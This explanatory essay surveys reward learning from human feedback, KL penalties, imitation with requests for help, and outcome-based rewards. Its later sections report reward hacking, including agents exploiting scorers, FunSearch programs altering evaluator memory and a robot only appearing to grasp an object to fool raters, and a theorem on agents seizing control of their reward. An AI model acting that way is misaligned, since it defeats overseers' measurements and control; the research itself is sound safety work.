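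The queries also missed one exploit. The researchers had added a hand-written bonus for eating an apple, triggered when the predicted reward rose and then suddenly dropped. The agent learned to collect the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. The search used to generate queries looked for high values of the learned reward without the bonus, so it did not target this exploit.

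### Choosing questions for language models

Language models can easily write many candidate responses, so active querying for them usually means choosing which two a person should compare. Asghari and colleagues, whose results on label efficiency appeared in the previous section, attach 100 small networks to one reward model. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every small network estimates the probability that a rater would prefer the first response, and the method selects the pair for which these estimates vary most. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the most variance gave two different answers, positive and neutral.

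The widest uncertainty does not always mark the best question. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that a rater's choice may already be predictable even if the size of the score gap is not. Suppose the gap between two responses lies somewhere from 1 to 5. The first response wins anywhere in that range. If the gap for another pair lies between −0.5 and 1, the range is narrower but the winner is unknown. They propose asking about the pair with the largest

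remaining uncertainty = D − |estimated gap|

where D is half the width of the range. The first pair scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the second 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the second is the one to ask about.

Zhao and Jun's rule can need far fewer labels than one that picks the pair with the widest range. When one of d unrelated pairs has a small true gap ε and the rest have a gap of 1, the number of labels needed in their analysis grows as d/ε² for the widest-range rule and d + 1/ε² for theirs. With 100 pairs and a small gap of 0.1, that gives 10,000 labels versus 200, leaving out constants and logarithms. However, the analysis is about predicting every winner correctly, and Zhao and Jun leave open how that translates into a better policy.

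### Does choosing beat asking at random?

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open-weight models answer each prompt and compared rules for choosing which two answers a language-model judge should label. They then trained one 8-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset with DPO, and separately trained a reward model. The table shows improvement over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

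| Rule for choosing the pair | Trained policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Widest uncertainty | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| One likely good answer, one likely bad | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Always a large model against a small one, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Asking about the most uncertain pair produced a worse policy than asking at random. It produced a slightly better reward model, but the difference falls just within what Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise. The two rules that seek a large gap did far better, beating random selection with 60,000 labels while using only 5,000 to 10,000. But the best policy came from the last rule, which assumes the larger model's answer is better without asking anyone. This suggests that much of the improvement probably comes from clear contrasts,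 which make good training examples for DPO, rather than from learning what people think of unfamiliar behavior.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest negative result. The researchers trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO. Their active method picked the prompts on which the policy's responses were most unpredictable, then the response pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward. Its win rate was not meaningfully higher than that of random selection, and each round took about 20 times as long. Active selection did help to prevent collapse in one fragile case, when they trained Gemma-2B to be harmless. Some runs with random pairs went badly wrong, and accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by about 10 to 12 points on average with two of the judges, whereas it hardly changed with active selection.

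A preference for large gaps worked well in one study but not in the other. One likely reason is that answers from 30 different models vary far more than several answers from one policy, so there is more to gain from choosing well. Oh and colleagues also took their measure from the policy itself, while the other study used an ensemble. They tested only one active method, and they suggest that a policy's own samples may already be informative enough for a random choice to work.

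None of these studies settles whether active selection finds rare strategies, because a response that appears once in 10,000 times would hardly change win rates or benchmark averages. If the policy writes 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts, such a response will turn up about 32 times. Random selection, which shows raters two of the 16, would include it about 4 times. A perfect selector would include it all 32 times, giving eight times as many labels where they are most needed. But if the policy never writes the response, neither method can show it to raters.

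### Exploration bonuses

To reach such responses, developers can change what the policy produces. Asghari and colleagues describe methods, among them exploratory preference optimization (XPO), that add an exploration bonus to steer the policy toward responses on which the reward model is uncertain. Such a bonus supplies the push toward novelty that Foster and colleagues found missing. In its simplest form, the policy trains on

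average predicted reward + c × disagreement among the reward models

Suppose a familiar response has an average score of 0.6 and a disagreement of 0.05, while an odd one has an average of 0.5 and a disagreement of 0.2. If c, the weight on disagreement, is 1, the totals are 0.65 and 0.70, so training favors the odd response and raters see it. If their labels reduce its disagreement to 0.05 and leave its average unchanged, its total falls to 0.55 and the policy returns to the familiar response.

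The bonus is less safe than ReQueST because, as in relabeling, the policy has to produce the uncertain behavior before anyone judges it. Developers who care more about safety than discovery can penalize disagreement instead, which keeps the policy near familiar behavior.

### When the reward models agree and are wrong

Both the bonus and the uncertainty queries rely on the reward models disagreeing about behavior they have not learned to judge. Suppose three reward models score two unfamiliar responses, X and Y, against a familiar response with a score of 0. The percentages are the chance that a rater prefers the unfamiliar response, calculated with the Bradley–Terry formula.

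| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Variance of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.0 (88%) | 0.0 (50%) | −2.0 (12%) | 0.097 |
| Y | 2.0 (88%) | 2.1 (89%) | 1.9 (87%) | 0.00007 |

An uncertainty rule selects X for raters to judge. They dislike X, and its scores fall. The rule doesn't select Y, even if Y is an exploit that every rater would reject. Training could then make Y common even if the reference policy hardly ever uses it, as in the earlier worked example.

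Models can agree like this because they have a lot in common. The members of the ReQueST ensemble differ only in their random starting weights, and all train on the same full set of labels. The small networks in the language-model studies share one large network that turns each response into a list of numbers. If two responses produce the same list, no small network can score them differently. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty is hard to estimate for neural reward models, and give this as a reason novelty queries help in practice.

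The best reply is that a system can ask about a behavior for reasons other than uncertainty. ReQueST also searches for behavior with high predicted reward, so it would find Y even if the models firmly agreed on its score. This is a strong argument for using several objectives, and it covers the exploits that matter most, since a policy moves toward whatever scores highest.

The method works less well for discovering good new strategies. Suppose Y were an excellent strategy that all three models scored at −0.5. It would not be selected for uncertainty, because the models agree, or for its score, because other responses would score higher and bad ones lower. Only the novelty objective might select it, but that objective is not always useful. In the digit experiment, novelty queries helped at first and later wasted labels, because images that counted as far from the training data looked to a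 person like more of the same digits.

### Limits of the generator and of the people

Asking people about unfamiliar behavior requires examples of it, which a generator trained on existing data may not be able to produce. Although ReQueST does not penalize unusual actions, its dynamics model has learned their consequences only where the data contain something similar. Rahtz and colleagues had to start their agents facing the red blocks, because otherwise the dynamics model filled in blocks at arbitrary places. They give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor. There is no intermediate state between safe and broken, so careful demonstrations contain no near misses to learn from. Practice with plastic cups might help, if the model generalizes from them. For helicopter aerobatics, they expect that ordinary exploration would not be enough and that someone would have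 to demonstrate the maneuvers.

A better simulator would ease this problem, and the problem mostly disappears where developers already have an accurate one, as in many games. For agents that work with software, a sandbox can serve as the simulator. It is less clear what could simulate the results of a strategy that depends on how people or markets react.

People find questions harder to answer as they become less familiar. In the car-racing game, unconstrained queries were incomprehensible even with a high weight on realism, so Reddy and colleagues had to start each imagined trajectory from a real situation and keep it close to what the dynamics model predicted. They also concede that for tasks such as managing a transit system, people may be unable to evaluate the agent's behavior meaningfully.

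Active querying makes that difficulty more pressing because it sends raters the cases they know least about. In almost all of these experiments, the labels came from a program or a language model whose judgment was treated as correct. In the 3D study, they came from human contractors, who only had to recognize an apple, a cliff edge and a red block. Rahtz and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that people can recognize unsafe situations in tasks of current practical interest. But they doubt the assumption will stay reasonable, since a future system might tamper with its reward in ways that are harmful precisely because people cannot recognize them.

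## The view that an AI should stay close to what people do

If people can't judge a strategy, asking them about it sooner or more often does little good. Some researchers would therefore keep the AI from using it at all. People know from long experience what ordinary human behavior leads to, but nobody can vouch for a strategy that no person has tried. On this view, an AI should pursue its reward in ways that people might, even though it will miss some good discoveries.

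Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain why staying close to human behavior should help. Designers usually choose a reward because it tracks their real goal when people behave normally. In one traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The goal is short commutes and the reward is average speed, which improve together under ordinary driving. A policy trained only for speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do that, so a policy that had to drive roughly as they do would probably have avoided it.

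### What the KL penalty measures

Developers usually enforce closeness with a KL penalty. They train the policy to maximize

average reward − γ × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where γ is again the strength of the penalty and

KL(policy ‖ reference) = average of ln(policy probability / reference probability)

The average is over the actions the policy takes, and the result is in nats because the logarithm is natural. For language models, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes applying the penalty to each token (a word or part of a word), while the reward model's score usually comes at the end of the response.

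If the reference policy takes an action once in 10,000 times and the trained policy always takes it, the divergence is ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats. This value is the same whether the action is a useful discovery or a harmful exploit, because it depends only on the probabilities.

The penalty also accumulates over a series of decisions. If a policy always makes a good choice that the reference makes one time in ten, each decision adds 2.3 nats. Forty such decisions add up to 92 nats, ten times the penalty for the single one-in-10,000 act. A limit on total divergence can therefore restrict consistently good judgment more than it restricts one bizarre step.

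Quantilization, proposed by Jessica Taylor, more directly limits how often an AI takes rare actions. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes an AI that ranks the demonstrators' actions by reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q at 0.1, the AI takes no action more than ten times as often as the demonstrators did, so if they took an action once in 10,000 times, the AI takes it at most once in 1,000. The cap applies equally to good and bad actions. In Carey's three test environments, quantilizers did better than agents that maximized a flawed reward. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the environment with a hopping robot, and only with q at 0.01.

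### Evidence that staying close helps

Laidlaw and colleagues compared several penalties on five tasks with flawed rewards. The table shows the true reward for each method at its best penalty strength (higher is better). The last column gives results for penalizing the chi-squared divergence between the situations and actions that the two policies encounter. The coverage coefficient is based on the same divergence.

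| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

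Without a penalty, training made the policy worse than its starting point on every task. The KL penalty prevented this collapse, but on the pandemic and insulin tasks it produced no real improvement over the reference. The insulin reward gave too much weight to the cost of the drug. A policy could stay close to the reference at each step by giving slightly less insulin, and over time the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the situations reached catches this drift. (For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two kinds of penalty coincide.)

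Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the flawed reward and the true one under the reference policy, and measure gains in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (gain in flawed reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

If r is 0.8 and χ² is 4, the square root is 1.2. A gain of 2 in the flawed reward then guarantees a true gain of at least 1, but a gain below 1.2 may come with no true gain. This is a good reason to stay close to what people do, although a developer who can't measure the true reward has to guess r, and therefore how strong to make the penalty.

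### When the reference is an imitation of people

The reference policy is usually a network that has learned to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the difference between the imitator and the people matters a great deal. In a situation where it has never seen people act, a careful imitator cannot rule out most actions, so it must give some probability to things people would never do.

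Suppose the imitator gives such an act a probability of 1 in 1,000, but the people it imitates would never do it. A policy that always takes the act is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, from the imitator and infinitely far from the people. A limit of 10 nats from the imitator would allow this policy.

The imitator might still look excellent. Training reduces KL(people ‖ imitator), which averages over what people do, so the bad act barely affects it because people never perform it. If the imitator is otherwise perfect, the divergence is ln(1/0.999), or about 0.001 nats.

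### The theorem on new situations

To see how large this gap can get, Cohen and colleagues analyze an ideal imitator that learns from the actions of trusted people. It uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and favors short ones by giving an explanation whose program is n bits long a starting weight of 2^(−n). An agent then seeks reward while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator below a limit.

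Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, and let v be any expected reward below the best achievable. Theorem 1 states that some policy π earns more than v and, for the rest of the agent's lifetime, satisfies

KL(π ‖ imitator) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) + d

in bits, where one bit is about 0.69 nats. K stands for the length of the shortest program that computes something. K(U) is thus the complexity of the agent's goal and K(E) the complexity of the event. The symbol ξ is the probability that the ideal predictor gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant for the code that searches for a policy. How people would behave after E appears nowhere in the formula. When the terms on the right are small, a policy can get nearly the highest possible reward at little cost, even if no person would ever act that way.

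The proof calls the right-hand side Δ and works as follows:

1. Take any explanation of people's behavior that the imitator considers. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until E happens and predicts π from then on.
2. The variant's program is at most Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Because E has never happened before, the original and the variant have predicted everything so far equally well. The data cannot favor either one, and the ratio of their weights stays the same.
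4. Every explanation has such a variant. When E happens, variants that predict π therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, so the imitator gives any course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π gives it. The divergence is then at most Δ bits.

If Δ were 20, the variants would hold about a millionth of the weight, and the agent could follow π for the rest of its lifetime using at most 13.9 nats of its allowance. It could also imitate people until E happened and keep the whole allowance for afterward.

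More training data barely helps, because it enters the bound only through K(E). As more things happen, an event has to be more complicated to be new, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Their proof relies on time steps that are easy to describe, such as the billionth, which is new when it arrives but takes a program very few bits to specify. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

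The theorem proves that a low-penalty policy of this kind exists, but not that training would find it. The result is alarming only if nearly maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues argue that it often would be, because an agent might permanently secure its reward by taking control of it away from people.

### An experiment with a silent teacher

They tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model trained to predict text. Mixtral played a student, and an agent built on the same model played a teacher. A smaller model rated how positive each student reply was, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Mixtral also served as the reference policy. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent's design prevented it from exceeding a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

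With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and silence left room for many such replies. The first few empty turns used up most of the budget. After that, Mixtral assigned silence a high probability, so further silence used almost none of it. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward the same behavior with moderate success.

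GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of conversations and chose Mixtral's original teaching over the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons and over the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budget, which halved the average budget per token. Empty turns stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. The researchers conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

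A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who stays silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." This is a guess about the data, but if it is right, the agent was further from real people than from the model that imitates them.

The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. They acknowledge that today's systems were too weak to show the failure the theorem describes, and that the agent's silence was bad teaching but not a catastrophe. The theorem also relies on policies with nearly maximal reward being simple *because* they maximize reward. Silence was simple for other reasons, so the experiment did not test this step. The researchers concede that Solomonoff induction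 is unrealistic but regard it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction, which real systems may come to resemble.

Some neural imitators have the opposite fault. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained networks to imitate experts on simulated robot tasks, such as opening a door with a robotic hand. Away from the demonstrations, the networks should have become less certain, but the variance of their predictions collapsed toward zero. For continuous movements, the KL penalty includes the term

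(policy's mean action − imitator's mean action)² / (2 × imitator's variance)

A gap of 1 adds 0.5 to the penalty when the imitator's standard deviation is 1, and 50 when it is 0.1. The penalty therefore pulled the policy toward the imitator's poor guesses in situations the experts had never visited. Rudner and colleagues got much better results from an imitator that became less certain away from the data, but an agent exploits that kind of uncertainty in Theorem 1. A KL penalty can thus block good behavior in new situations if the imitator is too confident, and allow bad behavior if the imitator is suitably unsure.

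### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to make the imitator ask for help when it is unsure, using the method from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

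Here is an invented example with three plausible models and three actions:

| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Asks for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% | |
| Model 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% | |
| Model 3 | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% | |
| Ordinary imitator (average) | 60% | 39.97% | 0.03% | 0% |
| Pessimistic imitator (lowest) | 50% | 29.9% | 0% | 20.1% |

An agent that always takes action C is only about 8 nats from the ordinary imitator but infinitely far from the pessimistic one, because in two plausible models, people never do C.

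The guarantee depends on a setting, α, that determines how unlikely a model can be and still count as plausible. If α is less than δ times the starting weight of the true model of the demonstrator, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true model always stays in the set. The lowest probability in the set cannot exceed the true one, so

KL(policy ‖ people) ≤ KL(policy ‖ pessimistic imitator)

and a limit on the distance from the imitator also limits the distance from the people. The guarantee assumes that the true model is among those the imitator considers, but it doesn't require an environment that resets after mistakes.

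The imitator asks for help less and less. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, taken over all steps, is finite. The imitator therefore can't keep asking 1% of the time indefinitely, but it could still ask with probability 1/√t at step t, or about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

They also ran a toy simulation of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million models to choose from. It asked for help an average of 487 times over 32,768 time steps, roughly 12,000 of which called for a recommendation. No client quit in any of 20 runs.

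### What the remedy costs

The most immediate problem is computation, since nobody has shown how to run this imitator at the scale of a modern language model. An ensemble of networks could approximate the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. As in active querying, the networks may agree and all be wrong.

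People must also remain available to answer the AI's questions, and a better algorithm can reduce this work only if human behavior has some learnable structure. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in a standard sense, the rate of asking can fall toward zero while the agent does nearly as well as the mentor at avoiding catastrophe. In the follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone when its situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks.

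The loss of discoveries is harder to avoid. A policy that stays close to people can still outperform them by consistently choosing the best of what they sometimes do. Cohen and colleagues hope for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" and acknowledge that their approach could limit more capable systems. The system could make a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 only if the imitator gave it enough probability or the people the system asks for help suggested it, and those people are unlikely to think of it.

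### Attempts to make caution practical

Since 2025, researchers have developed related methods, though they have mostly approximated parts of the idea. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the KL limit and make the agent itself wary of novelty. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's initial beliefs allow for a reward of −L. After long experience of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and a great deal to lose. If it assigns probability p to receiving −L from now on, its expected reward is at most

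1 − (L + 1) × p

and a trusted mentor takes over once the expected reward falls to −1. With L at 999, a p of 0.2% is enough. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, for a large enough L, the agent never causes a given simple kind of event before a mentor has. Their agent is not computable either. They note that it treats good and bad novelty alike, so it cannot reach achievements that are beyond its mentors, and that it might build a successor without the same restraint.

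A more practical relative comes from Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. Their algorithm draws an answer from one of k models at random and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it) / (average of all k probabilities)

With three models and s set to 2, the algorithm always accepts an answer to which all three give the same probability and never accepts one that only one model could have produced. This excludes some good answers, a loss Kalai and colleagues accept because "a lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one." After R rejections, the algorithm gives no answer. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are. Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on image generation and artificial distributions.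 Language models are a harder case because even harmless ones may rarely give similar probabilities to the same long answer.

Other researchers build caution into the reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of atypical answers when a system picks the best of many. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to be pessimistic. Policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty, while those trained with the pessimistic one did better without it. This suggests that keeping a policy close to the reference partly substitutes for a reward model that developers can trust.

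Developers may not accept the loss of performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that making agents optimize less strongly would probably restrict their planning so much that it would not be cost-effective. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training language models to reason at length, omits the KL penalty because such models can move far from their starting point. Its reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, which a program can check without anyone approving the method.

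## The view that measured outcomes should replace human judgment

Some researchers would use checked results, as DAPO does, wherever possible. They would reward an agent for what its actions cause instead of how those actions look to a person. The agent could then use a strategy that nobody has seen, since nobody would have to recognize it as good in advance.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is the best-known statement of this view. David Silver led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton developed some of the field's basic methods. They object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert scores an agent's proposal, such as a treatment or an experiment, before anyone knows the result. They argue that this usually limits performance, because the agent can't discover better strategies that its raters undervalue. They would instead use grounded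 rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. For example, an AI language tutor might be rewarded for its student's exam results, and an agent that designs materials might be rewarded for their tensile strength in a simulation.

For Silver and Sutton, people can still supply a grounded reward if they judge an action after its consequences rather than before. In one of their examples, a user eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty. They expect this feedback to produce better recipes than the judgment of an expert who assesses the recipe before anyone has baked it. The evaluators who taught the simulated robot its backflip saw how it moved and landed, so their comparisons were already partly grounded, which may help explain why they could teach something that nobody could demonstrate.

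### AlphaGo trained on human preferences

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had made a related argument a year earlier in *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024). He imagines using RLHF to train AlphaGo, which actually learned from games that it won or lost. People would compare perhaps 100,000 pairs of board positions, and AlphaGo would train against the resulting reward model, which Karpathy calls a "vibe check".

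Karpathy thinks this would fail, partly because people's impressions of a position are a poor substitute for winning. He considers it a worse problem that training would soon find positions that scored highly by chance but were unlike any in the data. He describes the same problem in language models, where an assistant may start answering many prompts with "The the the the the the" because the reward model rates it as excellent. Developers can add such answers to the training data, but he expects training to find others. The relabeling experiments described earlier partly support this expectation, since new labels reduced over-optimization without ending it.

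He still considers RLHF useful, because judging answers is often easier than writing them. He also admits that summarizing an article or telling a joke has no obvious equivalent of winning a game. Since then, developers have widely used automatic checks in mathematics and programming. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, credit these checks with large gains in reasoning. But they say creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent interactions may have several valid outcomes, which no simple check can score.

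### New strategies with familiar results

An outcome reward can score an unfamiliar strategy because the strategy's result is often familiar. Suppose developers have a large set of recorded games, half of them wins, and none contains a certain opening. A new policy always plays that opening and always wins. If they measure coverage over moves, the ratio for the opening is infinite and the earlier bound on the reward model's error promises nothing. If they measure it over results, the ratio for a win is 1 / 0.5, or 2, and the coverage coefficient is

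C = √(2² × 0.5) ≈ 1.4

A reward that depends only on the result works well even for strategies that never appeared in the data. In Go, developers don't even need labels, because the rules determine who won.

This works only if a recorded win means the same thing however the agent achieved it. Formal mathematics comes closest to meeting that condition.

### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematicians, and now AI systems, use the language Lean to write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a small program, called the kernel, to check every step. The kernel accepts any step that follows from the rules, even one no mathematician would have thought of. It applies the same rules to every proof, whereas a reward model would have to extrapolate to score a very strange one.

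Google DeepMind rewarded AlphaProof for correct proofs. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years, then generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning with a formal proving system. Harris (2025) notes in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* that AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2024.

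AI systems have since gone well beyond competition problems. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI obtained an AI-generated proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus intensely only for a short time. Yang Liang's Chinese news report *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs* (2026) describes the key step as a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. OpenAI had a Lean version of the proof the next day.

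Some discoveries are easy to check even without such software. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It says that if such a map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map can undo it. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample found with the AI system Claude Fable. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives it in full. With the variables renamed, its three coordinates are:

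- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map sends (0, 0, −1/4) to (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so the first coordinate of the image is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are again 0. The map sends two different points to the same point, so it has no inverse. A brief calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map refutes the conjecture.

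Finding the map was much harder, because more than a thousand coefficients have to cancel at once. Tao thinks brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports an independent check of the map in another proof system, Isabelle. None of these checks required anyone to judge whether the approach looked promising.

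People still have to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture they care about. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results with Lean proofs. A commentary by noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, explains that the kernel guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. A mismatch between that statement and the conjecture would produce "a theorem that is true and off target", with no error message. But a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so people have much less to judge.

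### Good measurements without good results

The main objection to outcome rewards is that they also reward exploits. In many tasks, an agent can produce a good measurement without the result the measurement was supposed to indicate. Scoring well on the training signal through behavior the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising AI behavior, good and bad, most of them new accounts from the researchers involved.

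Two of the cases come from a benchmark based on the video game StarCraft II, in which each unit of an army has its own AI agent. The designers rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some enemy shields regenerate, so instead of killing those units, the agents let the shields recover and attacked again. In experiments without these intermediate rewards, the agents' reward kept rising and the researchers thought training was going well. When they looked at the behavior, they found that the agents had learned to leave the area in which they controlled their units, so that StarCraft's built-in AI took over and fought for them. The researchers changed how the simulator handled its boundary.

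A check that works on weaker agents can fail on stronger ones. In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers set an agent the task of reaching a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The reward program checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent. The agent passed this check 40% of the time, a rate the researchers called unprecedented, but they found that it did so without leaving the first level. It hunted a particular monster there and ate it, which made the agent hallucinate. Hallucination changes how nearby monsters appear, and eventually one looked like the Oracle. Earlier agents had not found this trick. The researchers suspect that theirs did because a language model's judgments of progress guided its exploration.

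A case from 2002 suggests that physical measurements are no harder to exploit than game scores. Researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, from real components. They withheld the capacitors that such a circuit normally needs. The winning circuit scored almost perfectly by acting as a radio and amplifying waves from nearby computers. The signal looked steady over the two milliseconds of output that the scoring program sampled, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly.

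Language models also engage in reward hacking, and their ability to write code gives them more ways to do it. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch, a language model writes programs, and an evaluator runs and scores them. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that some programs manipulated their inputs or triggered edge cases in the scoring code. In one case, the system found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match. Dharna and colleagues conclude that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, do not solve reward hacking and can "supercharge" it.

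Replacing measurements with human raters wouldn't necessarily help. Dharna and colleagues include the robot discussed earlier, which fooled its raters by only appearing to grasp an object. A sensor measuring whether the object had left the table would probably have exposed the trick.

### Telling a discovery from an exploit

In several of these cases, researchers could tell a discovery from an exploit by using a test that the AI could not influence. FunSearch produced both. Its best-known discovery concerns cap sets, which are sets of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. FunSearch helped find much larger cap sets, which led to the biggest improvement in 20 years to the known lower bound on their maximum size. Anyone can check a proposed set against the definition, and a program cannot pass that check by altering the evaluator's memory. The researchers also read the programs,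 noticed a symmetry in some of them, and used it to narrow the search, which is how they found the larger sets.

A surprising result may be a real discovery rather than an exploit. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that searched for new quantum optics experiments in simulation. It had two sources of photon pairs, each giving up to three-dimensional entanglement, and Krenn assumed that 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions was the limit. The program found a state with 10, which could easily have been a bug. After days of discussion, Krenn and his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, worked out that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that was not in Krenn's instructions. The experiment it designed leaves it undetermined which source produced the photons, and this adds a dimension. The finding led to a link between quantum optics and graph theory, and several groups have since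 confirmed some of the resulting predictions in the laboratory.

A fusion experiment is harder to classify. Researchers trained a controller to keep plasma stable inside a tokamak, a reactor that confines plasma with magnetic coils. The controller did so for two seconds, which the physicists had not thought possible. But it used coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to do it again in case something broke. The team then removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it successfully.

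The controller really had kept the plasma stable, and more accurate measurements would only have confirmed it. But experts who knew the equipment noticed that the reward left out wear on the machine. An independent test can therefore show that a result is real without showing that it is worth having.

Such tests also become harder to find as training relies less on people. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence. If the same model writes the tasks and judges the answers, the policy may already have trained against every available check.

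### Letting users correct the reward

Silver and Sutton expect rewards to need correction and propose a two-level scheme. At the lower level, the agent maximizes a reward built from measured signals. At the upper level, user feedback adjusts how the reward selects and combines those signals, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning. They suggest that a neural network could combine the signals, taking the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input.

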